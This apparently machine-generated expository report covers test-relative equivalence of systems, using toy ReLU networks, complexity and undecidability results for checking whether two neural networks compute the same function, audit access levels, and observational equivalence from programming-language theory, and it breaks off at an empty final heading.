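# Test-relative equivalence from computer science and what it means for AI models

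## Sameness relative to a set of tests

In computer science, two systems count as equivalent when no test from an agreed set can tell them apart. For example, two sorting programs that return the same list for every input, at different speeds, are equivalent if the tests check only the output, but not if they also measure running time. Theorists have defined several precise notions of equivalence this way for programs, interacting processes and cryptographic systems. People now make similar claims about AI models, such as that a compressed model is still the same model, or that the model behind a web service is the one its provider advertises. The meaning of such a claim depends on which tests it covers.

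### The general definition

Pavlovic and Fauser (2014), in *Smooth coalgebra*, start from a family of systems, a family of tests and a type of observation, which may be a verdict such as pass or fail or a measured number. Running a test t on a system S yields one observation, T(S, t). Two systems S and R are then indistinguishable under exactly this condition:

T(S, t) = T(R, t) for every test t in the family.

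The family of tests is called the test class. The equivalence class of S consists of all systems that no test in the test class distinguishes from S. Pavlovic and Fauser trace the idea to the automata theorist E. F. Moore, who suggested building the smallest version of a machine by merging states that no experiment distinguishes. They also stress that the choice of systems does not dictate the choice of tests, so varying the tests on the same machines can produce many different equivalences.

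Adding tests can split an equivalence class but never merge two, so a larger test class gives an equivalence that is the same or finer. If S and R agree on every test in a class, they agree on every test in any smaller class inside it, but agreement on the smaller class doesn't guarantee agreement on the larger one. Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann (2021) use this rule in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* to order a well-known catalogue of equivalences between processes. The equivalences can't all be ranked from coarsest to finest, because some are incomparable, meaning that each separates systems the other treats as equivalent.

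For AI models, a coarse test might compare only overall scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking). Two models that both get 800 of 1,000 questions right may have as few as 600 correct answers in common. Comparing the answers question by question is a finer test, and comparing outputs on every possible input is finer still. The finest test compares the two models' internal numbers one by one.

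### Three small networks

Those internal numbers are the weights. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) defines a neural network as a graph of simple operations that together compute a function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. Most of the operations multiply incoming values by weights and add a constant, the bias (from here on, "weights" includes biases). Others apply a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layout of the graph and the weights together determine the network's function.

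Take a network A with one input x and two hidden neurons, "hidden" meaning that they sit between input and output:

A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. Both neurons have input weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −1, and their output weights are 1 and −1, respectively.

Network B is A with the neurons swapped, so its biases are (−1, 0) and its output weights are (−1, 1). The two networks have different lists of parameters, but they compute the same function because the order of terms in a sum does not matter.

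Network C keeps A's two neurons in A's order and adds three more:

C(x) = A(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 3) + 200·ReLU(x − 3.01) − 100·ReLU(x − 3.02)

C's extra neurons contribute nothing up to x = 3. C's output then falls from 1 to 0 between 3 and 3.01 and returns to 1 by 3.02, after which the three extra terms cancel exactly. If an output above 0.5 means "yes" and anything else means "no", C returns "no" for inputs between 3.005 and 3.015, where A and B return "yes". The three networks give the same answer for all other inputs.

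| Test class | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at each whole number from −5 to 5 | same | same | same |
| Yes or no, on every input | same | different | different |
| Exact output, on every input | same | different | different |
| Value of the first hidden neuron, on every input | different | same | different |
| Full list of weights | different | different | different |

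The third and fourth rows are incomparable in the sense of Bisping and colleagues. The output tests group A with B, while the test on the first hidden neuron groups A with C. Whether looking inside a network gives a finer test therefore depends on what the tester reads there and whether the tester also keeps the output tests.

Random sampling would also easily miss the dip in C. A random input between 0 and 10 has a 1 in 500 chance of landing in it, so a hundred random inputs miss it about 82% of the time, and a thousand miss it about 14%. The average gap between A and C over that range is 0.001, though the largest gap is 1.

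Pairs like A and B are common. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, call two networks functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. A hidden layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every output unchanged. Deng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed layout, reorderings and positive rescalings are the only sufficiently regular transformations of the whole space of weights that always preserve the function.

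Individual networks can coincide in further ways, even when their layouts differ. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example of ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers with one neuron each and computes exactly the same function as A. There is no way even to line up its weights with A's. So a mismatch in weights is very weak evidence of a difference in behaviour, and deciding from the weights whether two large networks compute one function can be very hard. (*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) calls reordered and rescaled networks "observationally equivalent", a term that programming-language theory uses for programs that behave alike inside every larger program.)

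### Which inputs count

A claim that two networks compute the same function sometimes covers only a set of test inputs much smaller than the set of all possible inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several ways to change a network's weights while preserving its function, including changing the input weights in any direction in which the input data have no component. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every image of a data set. The weight attached to that pixel can then take any value without changing the outputs on those images, but the original and altered networks may give different outputs on an image where that pixel is bright.

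Albarghouthi considers replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one. He points out that requiring the same class on every possible image is a very strong condition, which real networks are highly unlikely to meet. Most combinations of pixels are also noise, and nobody cares how a network classifies them. His more practical version uses a finite set of images and makes two slightly brighter or darker variants of each. The old network classifies one variant, the new network classifies the other, and both must give the same class.

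Because that version lets the two networks receive different inputs, a network can fail to be equivalent to itself. With a tolerance of 0.1 around x = 0.5, for example, network A may receive 0.45 in one run and 0.55 in the other, and return "no" and then "yes". The condition therefore tests both sameness and robustness, meaning stability under small changes to the input. An engineer may well want both, but a failed check would not show which one was missing.

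### Language models and what a tester can reach

Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a function that takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so two models that agree on the next token after every possible text also agree on the probability of every whole text. The converse also holds if no token ever gets probability zero, because dividing the probability of a text by the probability of the same text without its last token gives the next-token probability. Under that condition, tests of next-token probabilities and tests of whole-text probabilities give the same equivalence between models.

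Nobody can run every test in either class. Baptista and colleagues give a limit of 4,096 tokens for one version of the Llama model. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are 10^16,384 texts of that length. A tester who receives a written reply also sees only one draw from the model's output distribution.

Even identical weights do not guarantee identical outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00 both times, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. *DiFR* (2025) explains that on a busy server this order often depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. A test that requires exactly equal outputs may therefore distinguish two runs of the same model.

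The tests a person can run depend on their access to the model. Under black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Under white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and the internal activations, which are the values that the neurons take on a given input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also counts fine-tuning the model as part of white-box access, and places "grey-box" arrangements in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. Black-box testers can use sets of test questions and search for troublesome inputs by trial and error. White-box testers can also steer the search with gradients, which describe how the output changes as the input changes. In network C, a white-box tester can read the location of the dip off the biases instead of hoping that an input lands in it. According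 to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough when a developer releases a minor update to an existing model. This is reasonable if someone already knows that the update is minor. The developer may know because it made the change, but an outside evaluator with black-box access has to rely largely on the developer's description.

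### The changes after which a model is "still the same"

Claims of sameness usually follow one of a few routine operations on a trained model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Going from 32 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory eightfold (*Compression Trinity*, 2026). Pruning removes weights or neurons, normally the ones that contribute least to the output. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a different and typically much smaller dataset, often to make it better at a particular kind of task.

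Compression methods such as quantization change a model's weights, so people who call the compressed model the same as the original can't mean sameness at the finest level. Claims are typically like the one in the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), that quantization shrinks a model "with only modest degradation" in performance. Performance here is an aggregate measure, which makes it a coarse test. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), drawing on earlier findings, concludes that evaluators of compressed models should also examine how the effects vary across subgroups and with the degree of compression.

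Rounding all of network C's weights to one decimal place, a crude form of quantization, changes the biases −3, −3.01 and −3.02 to −3. The three extra terms then cancel everywhere, and the dip disappears. Pruning the three extra neurons has the same effect. Either operation gives C exactly the same function as A, but a tester who compares outputs at whole numbers before and after will find no change. Compression removes an oddity in this toy case, but rounding could as easily create a dip as erase one.

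### Exact sameness and closeness

Every equivalence that fits the general definition is transitive because equality of observations is transitive. If one system matches a second on every test and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. This need not hold when the systems' observations are only close rather than equal.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues consider exact agreement on all inputs often too strict, so *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) defines looser relations. One of these, ε-equivalence, requires the outputs of two networks to differ by less than a tolerance ε on every input in a stated region. This relation need not be transitive. If one variant of a network adds 0.08 to the original's output and a second variant adds 0.16, then with ε = 0.1 the original is equivalent to the first variant and the first variant to the second,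 but the original is not equivalent to the second. After n steps, each within ε, the total gap is only guaranteed to be below n times ε, so small differences can accumulate over a long series of model versions.

Another of their relations, top-1 equivalence, requires two classifiers to choose the same class on every input in the region. Eleftheriadis and colleagues list it among the approximate notions, but it is transitive, because the chosen class either matches or doesn't. Neither top-1 equivalence nor ε-equivalence implies the other. Two networks that assign the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) to three classes have nearly identical outputs but different top classes. Two that assign (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have the same top class but give it very different probabilities.

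Rounding outputs to the nearest tenth and requiring the results to be equal restores transitivity, but it puts the boundaries in arbitrary places. For example, 0.249 and 0.251 count as different, while 0.251 and 0.349 count as the same. People who work with real models mostly keep the tolerance and give up transitivity. They then have to say which two versions they compared, because version 3 can be close to version 2, and version 2 close to version 1, without version 3 being close to version 1.

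## What cannot be decided about two networks, and what is only hard

Nobody can run every test in an infinite test class. Sometimes a proof can replace the tests, as with networks A and B, which add the same two terms in a different order. Whether one procedure can decide if any two systems are equivalent depends on the kind of system. No such procedure exists for ordinary programs. There is a fast one for networks with one hidden layer, and the known procedures for deeper networks are correct but can take far too long.

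### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program M ever stops when it runs on a given input w. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no algorithm can do this for every M and w.

Program equivalence is undecidable too. Take any machine M and input w, and write a program P that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Let Z be the program that returns 0 on every input. If M never halts on w, P and Z agree on every input. If M halts after 5,000 steps, they differ from n = 5,000 onwards. An algorithm that could decide whether P and Z are equivalent would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do in general.

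P and Z both finish on every input, so the difficulty does not come from programs that run forever. Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal any difference between them, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends, and agreement on any finite number of inputs does not prove equivalence.

Rice's theorem generalizes this. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call a property extensional if it depends only on the function that a program computes. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) is undecidable. "Computes the same function as Z" is one such property, so equivalence is undecidable even when one of the two programs is always the simple program Z.

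The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself. Anyone can check whether two programs have the same text, or whether two networks have the same list of weights. Equivalence under a finer test class can therefore be much easier to check than equivalence under a coarser one.

### Recurrent networks and idealized transformers

Rice's theorem applies to a class of AI models if its members can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The classic candidates are recurrent neural networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for what they call RNN machines, which can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU, but can also raise and lower counters and jump between instructions. The counters and jumps alone are enough to imitate any Turing machine, so we learn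 little about the network part from the theorem.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove undecidability for an ordinary recurrent network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, provided its numbers can have any number of digits. They use a construction by Siegelmann in which a single neuron stores a string of zeros and ones as the base-4 digits of one number. Simple arithmetic adds or removes a digit at the front, so the neuron works as a stack. Two stacks and a finite set of rules are enough to imitate a Turing machine. Another neuron holds 0 until the imitated machine halts, and then holds 1.

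They turn this network into a language model with a single token, "a", and an end marker. The score of "a" is the value of the halting neuron, the score of the end marker is always 0, and each probability is proportional to 2 raised to the score. While the imitated machine runs, both scores are 0 and both probabilities are 1/2. When it halts, the probability of "a" rises to 2/3. The model is therefore equivalent to a fair coin, which continues or stops with equal probability at each step, if and only if the machine never halts. A recurrent network with all its output weights at zero is also a fair coin, so the argument also covers pairs of recurrent networks, a result Marzouk and de la Higuera credit to earlier work by Chen and colleagues. No algorithm can compute a distance between two such models either, since the distance would be zero exactly when they were equivalent.

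The problem can become decidable again if we ask only whether the two models' probabilities for some text differ by more than a tolerance c. Marzouk and de la Higuera go through the texts one by one, comparing the two probabilities and adding them to each model's total, until both totals reach at least 1 − c. Each remaining text then has a probability of at most c under both models, so no remaining difference can be larger than c.

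The drawback is that long texts hardly count. With c = 0.001, each model can give fewer than 1,000 texts a probability above 0.001, so at most 2,000 texts can show a difference. A reply of 250 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a total probability of about 10^−75, so two models could disagree about every long text and still pass.

The procedure also works only if each model's probabilities for finite texts add up to 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a coin-toss model that fails this condition. If the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads and the sequence never ends, so the probabilities of all finite sequences add up to only 1/2. With c = 0.001, the running total would never reach 0.999 and the procedure would never stop. According to Chen and colleagues, no algorithm can decide for every recurrent ReLU network whether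 the total is 1.

Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, have no hidden state of this kind, but they take all the tokens they have already produced as input. Theorists have proved that idealized transformers are also Turing-complete (able to imitate any Turing machine) if they have unlimited precision and can produce any number of intermediate tokens before the final output. These tokens serve as the Turing machine's tape, so equivalence is undecidable for the same reason as before.

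### Finite models and enumeration

In practice, models run with limited precision. A hidden state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000 possible values, or about 10^4,816. A recurrent network of that size is a finite-state machine, and a pair of them has at most about 10^9,633 joint states. If their next-token probabilities ever differ, they differ after some text with fewer tokens than there are joint states. Any longer text passes through some joint state twice, and removing the tokens between the two visits leaves a shorter text that ends in the same joint state. Checking all texts up to that length therefore decides whether the two networks are equivalent on inputs of any length.

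A transformer's limited context window makes the set of possible inputs finite, so equivalence between deployed models can in principle be decided by running both on every possible input. But the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows 128,256^250, or about 10^1277, possible replies of 250 tokens to a single prompt. A computer comparing 10^18 replies per second since the Big Bang would have compared about 4 × 10^35 of them by now.

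Trying every input is practical only when the inputs are very small. Network A takes one number. If that number is 32 bits long, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and checking them all at a billion per second takes about four seconds. With two such inputs, the same check takes about 585 years. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10^1,888 possible images.

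Equivalence remains hard to decide when only the length of the texts is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that comparing a recurrent network that has unlimited precision with a simple automaton on all texts of up to m tokens is EXP-hard. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and the result does not depend on any unproved assumption. The size of the problem counts only the digits of m, so a limit of a million adds very little to it. With a tolerance as well as a length limit, the problem is still NP-hard, even for a network that needs only 2 bits per weight. However, that network keeps no memory, and the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton it is compared with. The proof also needs a tolerance that shrinks exponentially as the texts get longer.

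Enumeration on a real machine compares the functions as the machine computes them, with rounding. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and its outgoing weights by 1/3 preserves the exact function, but 1/3 has no exact binary form, so the last digits of the output may change. The results below assume that weights are exact fractions and that arithmetic is done without rounding.

### One hidden layer is easy, two are hard

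Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by how fast the running time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Problems in P can be solved in time polynomial in that size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Network equivalence is in coNP because a single input on which two networks differ proves that they are not equivalent. No similarly short certificate is known for proving that two networks are equivalent.

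The hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete. Any problem in coNP can be translated into any of these in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would prove that P = NP. Most theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but the question is open.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) classify the complexity of deciding whether two ReLU networks give the same output on every real input. They subtract one network's output from the other's, which gives a single network that is zero everywhere exactly when the two are equivalent. The problem is in P for networks with one hidden layer and coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

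The fast algorithm works because each ReLU neuron in a single hidden layer bends the function at a fixed place, which is a point for one input and a line for two. The bend is equally strong along the whole line, so only neurons that bend along the same line can cancel it. The algorithm groups the neurons by where they bend and adds up the strengths in each group. If any total is not zero, the networks differ. If every total is zero, the difference between the networks has no bends, so the networks are equal if they agree at n + 1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs.

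Of the three small networks from the first section, A and B are equivalent, but C is different. A − B bends at 0 with strengths 1 and −1, and at 1 with strengths −1 and 1. The strengths add up to zero at each point, so A − B is a straight line. It is also zero at any two points we check, so it is zero everywhere. A − C has bends of strength 100, −200 and 100 at 3, 3.01 and 3.02, with no other bends at the same points to cancel them. A few additions are therefore enough to find the dip in C, which a hundred random inputs usually miss.

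A second hidden layer can confine a difference to a tiny spot. Stargalla and colleagues use this to turn logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called SAT, asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". They build a network with n inputs that computes

f(x) = max(0, 1/(n + 1) − D(x) − K(x)).

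D(x) adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 (false) and 1 (true). K(x) adds a penalty for each clause, equal to 1 minus the total truth of its parts, or zero if that is negative. At an assignment that satisfies the formula, both penalties are zero and f equals 1/(n + 1). f is zero except at and near such assignments. The network is therefore equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly if no assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is coNP-complete.

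The term D rules out fractional truth values such as 1/2. The four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" can't all hold, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 every clause has a total truth of 1 and K is zero. Without D, the network would have a bump there.

With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 assignments to try. The bump at a satisfying assignment fills less than 10^−200 of the cube of inputs between 0 and 1, so random sampling has no realistic chance of finding it.

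An input on which two networks differ could take a great many digits to write down, so Stargalla and colleagues use a list of which neurons are on and which are off as the certificate instead. Across the inputs that share a list, both networks are linear, and a computer can quickly check whether they differ there. For A and C, one certificate lists the neurons with biases 0, −1 and −3 as on and the other two as off. It covers the inputs from 3 to 3.01, where A is 1 and C is 1 − 100(x − 3).

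### Tolerances, top classes and yes-or-no answers

For ReLU networks, accepting approximate agreement does not make the problem easier in this sense. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for all the usual ways of measuring the gap between two lists of outputs. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any allowed input to a single network produces an output with certain properties, and construct a second network whose output is at least ε away from the first one's exactly where those properties hold. The complexity of top-1 equivalence was unclear until Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that it is coNP-complete too.

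The SAT network makes both results plausible. Multiplying its output by n + 1 raises the bumps to height 1, so they exceed a tolerance of 0.5. For top-1 equivalence, each network can have two classes. The first class always scores 0.5, and the second scores the height of the bump in one network and zero in the other. The two networks then predict different classes only at a bump.

Equivalence under a coarser test can be harder to check than exact equivalence. For networks with one hidden layer, exact equivalence is in P, but deciding whether such a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026). If a positive output means "yes", this is the same as deciding whether the network differs from one that always answers "no". An exact comparison can be done one bend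 at a time, while the yes-or-no comparison depends on the network's maximum output, which all the bends determine together.

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer that take only zeros and ones as inputs and answer yes or no. Deciding whether such a network always answers "no" is NP-hard. They then weaken the claim so that an algorithm can check it by reading a number of weights that does not depend on the size of the network. The algorithm accepts, with probability at least 2/3, any network that always answers "no". With the same probability, it rejects any network that would need changes to more than a set fraction of its weights before it answered "no" on nearly all inputs. It gives no guarantee about a network that answers "yes" on a few rare inputs, which may be the ones an auditor cares about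 most.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They are compatible with verification software that settles many particular pairs of networks.

### Comparing weights instead of functions

Some networks' weights can be changed in ways other than reordering and rescaling neurons without changing the function. If reordering and rescaling were the only ways, a computer could put two networks into a standard order and scale and compare them number by number. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) works out the other ways for some networks with two hidden layers, counting the output as the third layer.

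One of their symmetries appears in a network with one neuron per layer. ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) both equal ReLU(x − 1), although the first neuron bends at 0 in one network and at −0.5 in the other. The second neuron is still off where the first one bends, so moving the bend doesn't change the output as long as the second bias is adjusted to compensate.

The complete description by Gegenfurtner and colleagues requires two conditions. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than there are inputs, which they call a bottleneck, and the weights must be generic, meaning roughly free of exact coincidences such as two neurons that bend along the same line. Under these conditions, there is freedom beyond reordering and rescaling neurons only if the second hidden layer has one of three sign patterns: a neuron with only negative weights and bias, a neuron with only positive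 ones, or a layer in which every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron and negative values elsewhere. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, at least 99% of all weight settings (by volume) have none of these patterns. Training does not pick weights uniformly at random, so the share may be different among trained networks.

The description also gives a polynomial-time test of equivalence. The test checks the signs in the second layer, matches the bends of the first layer, and then compares what remains as a network with one hidden layer. If a bend is hidden, the test must solve for one unknown shift and, if the second layer has a single neuron, read off some sign changes.

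This does not contradict the coNP-completeness result, because the SAT networks meet neither condition. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with n inputs and 4n + m neurons in the first layer, and all the weights are 0, ±1 or ±2. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that equivalence is coNP-hard without the bottleneck condition, and also with a bottleneck but without generic weights. For generic weights without a bottleneck, they have strong evidence of hardness but no proof, because they don't know an efficient way to nudge an arbitrary hard example into a generic one.

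I would expect few practical comparisons to fall within the easy case.

Pruning sets weights to exactly zero, and quantization gives many weights the same value. The generic condition excludes these kinds of coincidence. The feed-forward layers of large language models are also usually wider than their inputs.

Comparing deep networks one pair of adjacent layers at a time can also miss an equivalence. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers together allow only reordering and rescaling, as do the second and third, but the whole network allows more. The first two layers produce only a limited range of values, and over that range the neurons of the third layer never switch off. The third layer then acts as a linear map, so its weights can mix in ways that ReLU would normally prevent.

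### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Many of the finer results about how long an algorithm must take assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT (SAT with at most three parts per clause) for n variables in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, as Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog. Lance Fortnow discussed the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The saving grows very slowly, since √log n is about 2.1 for a hundred variables and 3.7 for a million.

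| Result | What it assumes | Since the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence is undecidable for programs and for recurrent networks with unlimited precision | nothing | stands |
| Exact equivalence is in P with one hidden layer and coNP-complete with any fixed number from two up | nothing | stands |
| ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are coNP-complete | nothing | stands |
| The coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | still an open conjecture |
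| Counting the linear regions of a network with n inputs, or deciding whether there are more than a fixed number, takes more than 2^o(n) time | the hypothesis | has lost its support |
| Enumerating all linear regions is essentially the fastest way to decide whether a network ever gives a positive output | the hypothesis | has lost its support |

Stargalla and colleagues give the bound on linear regions (the pieces on which a network's function is linear) for networks with two or more hidden layers. They also give a version in terms of the number of bits needed to describe the network, 2^o(√bits), which is no longer supported either. Both bounds are for regions, not equivalence, but the same SAT networks would have given a bound for equivalence.

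The claim about enumeration comes from a paper by Froese and colleagues dated September 3, 2026, a few weeks before the refutation. They showed that, for a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow at least as fast as the number of hidden neurons raised to a constant multiple of the number of inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent is instead a constant multiple of the number of layers. Both bounds assumed the hypothesis.

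Their NP-hardness results did not, and neither did a set of W-hardness results. The W-hardness results suggest that, even for networks with few inputs, no algorithm has a running time that is a fixed polynomial times a factor depending only on the number of inputs. Their proofs still hold, but ruling out such an algorithm also requires a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that conjecture and was one of the main reasons to believe it.

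A bound may still be true even if the assumption behind it fails. The proofs translate formulas into networks, so a faster algorithm for networks would have given a faster one for formulas, but a faster algorithm for formulas does not necessarily give one for networks. A network can be translated back into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula generally has many more variables than the network has inputs, which can easily cancel the small saving from the faster algorithm.

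## Observational equivalence and the contexts a model is used in

People usually run models inside larger programs, rather than on their own as in this report so far. A classifier usually sits inside a program that prepares the image and acts on the label, and a language model sits inside a chat service or a coding tool. Since the 1960s, programming-language theorists have studied how parts of a program behave inside the whole, because a programmer who replaces one part needs to know whether the rest will still work.

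They call the rest of the program a context. It is a program with a gap, written C[ ], and filling the gap with a fragment M gives a complete program C[M]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) defines two fragments M and N as observationally equivalent if, for every context C and every value v,

C[M] finishes with value v if and only if C[N] finishes with value v.

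This relation is also called contextual equivalence. The course notes *The λ Insight Formally and the Science of Syntax* credit the definition to J. H. Morris's 1968 doctoral thesis and rank it as the thesis's most lasting contribution. Plotkin (1977) explains that two program fragments are equivalent if either can replace the other in any program without changing what the program does. Robin Milner treated a context as an environment that a component might operate in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that two systems are indistinguishable if "we cannot tell them apart without pulling them apart".

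Observing only whether programs finish gives the same equivalence as observing the values they return, as long as the language allows contexts to check results and loop forever. If C[M] returns 10 and C[N] returns 11, a larger context can check the result and loop forever unless it is 10, so it finishes with M but not with N.

### Two ways to add up the numbers to n

The functions *loop* and *formula* both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The function *loop* sets a variable called *total* to 0, adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and returns *total*. The function *formula* returns n(n + 1)/2. Both return the same result for every n, such as 10 for n = 4.

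Suppose *total* is a shared variable, which other parts of the program can read. A context can then set *total* to 0, call the function with n = 4, ignore the answer and return *total*. The result is 10 with *loop* and 0 with *formula*. If *total* is private to *loop*, no context can do this, and the two functions are equivalent again.

*loop* and *formula* stay equivalent only if programs can't read a clock. At a billion additions per second, *loop* takes about a second for n = 1,000,000,000, while *formula* takes a few billionths of a second. A context that times the call can easily be used to distinguish them. Most theories of equivalence deliberately leave out the clock, because otherwise every speed-up would count as a change in behaviour and a compiler could hardly optimize anything. Memory is harder to leave out, because ordinary programs depend on it, and *Equivalence in functional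 languages with effects* extends the line of work from Morris and Plotkin to languages whose programs can change memory.

### Why the definition covers every context

One function returns its input x on the first call and 0 on every later call. Another always returns x. A tester who restarts the program before each call can't distinguish them, whatever inputs the tester tries. But the context f(5) + f(5) gives 5 with the first function and 10 with the second.

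Observational equivalence rules out such surprises, because if M and N are equivalent, then so are C[M] and C[N] for any context C. Placing C[M] inside a further context D gives D[C[M]], which is M inside the larger context D[C[ ]], and the definition already covers that context. A relation that is preserved in every context in this way is called a congruence. Observational equivalence is also the largest congruence under which equivalent complete programs give the same result, so any coarser relation would allow some swaps that change a program's result.

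Agreement on a list of test inputs is not a congruence. Network C from the first section, which has a narrow dip near 3.01, matches network A at every whole number from −5 to 5. But if each network is placed inside a program that computes f(3 + x/100), then at x = 1 the program returns 1 with A and 0 with C.

A context can also turn small differences between models into large ones. Two networks whose outputs never differ by more than 0.08 are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1, but a program that multiplies the output by 100 can turn that gap into 8. The loop that writes a language model's reply can also amplify small differences, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. If two models pick the same next token 99.9% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they write identical replies of 1,000 tokens only about 37% of the time.

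### Full abstraction

Nobody can check every context, so theorists represent a fragment's meaning with a mathematical object, such as the function it computes. If the meaning of a whole program depends only on the meanings of its parts, and programs with the same meaning give the same result, then fragments with the same meaning are observationally equivalent. A theory of meaning is fully abstract if the converse also holds, so that any two fragments with different meanings behave differently in some context.

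Plotkin showed how the converse can fail. He studied PCF, a small language in which a program does one thing at a time, and wrote two fragments that take a function f of two truth values. Each fragment checks that f(true, Ω) and f(Ω, true) are both true and that f(false, false) is false, where Ω is a computation that never finishes. If all three checks succeed, one fragment returns 0 and the other returns 1.

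No function written in PCF can pass the checks. If it evaluates its first argument first, it runs forever on f(Ω, true), and if it evaluates its second argument first, it runs forever on f(true, Ω). If it ignores both arguments, it can't return true in one case and false in another. Both fragments therefore run forever in every context. The standard mathematical model of PCF still gives them different meanings, because it includes a "parallel or" that returns true as soon as either argument is true. Plotkin proved that once a parallel operation is added to the language, two fragments are equivalent exactly when the model gives them the same meaning. Contexts can then supply parallel or, so these two fragments are no longer equivalent.

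We can treat a network's function as its meaning. Two networks with the same function agree in every context that only feeds them inputs and reads their outputs. Networks that agree in all of those contexts may still have different functions if the contexts can't supply every input. In the first section, changing the weight on a pixel that is black in every image changed the network's function, but no program that handles only those images can detect the change.

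Equivalence can remain undecidable even when the data are restricted to a finite set. Ralph Loader proved that no algorithm decides observational equivalence for a reduced version of PCF that has no recursion and no data except truth values. Each type has finitely many functions, but no algorithm can determine in general which of them programs in the language can compute, and therefore which contexts exist.

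### Tests that a system may or must pass

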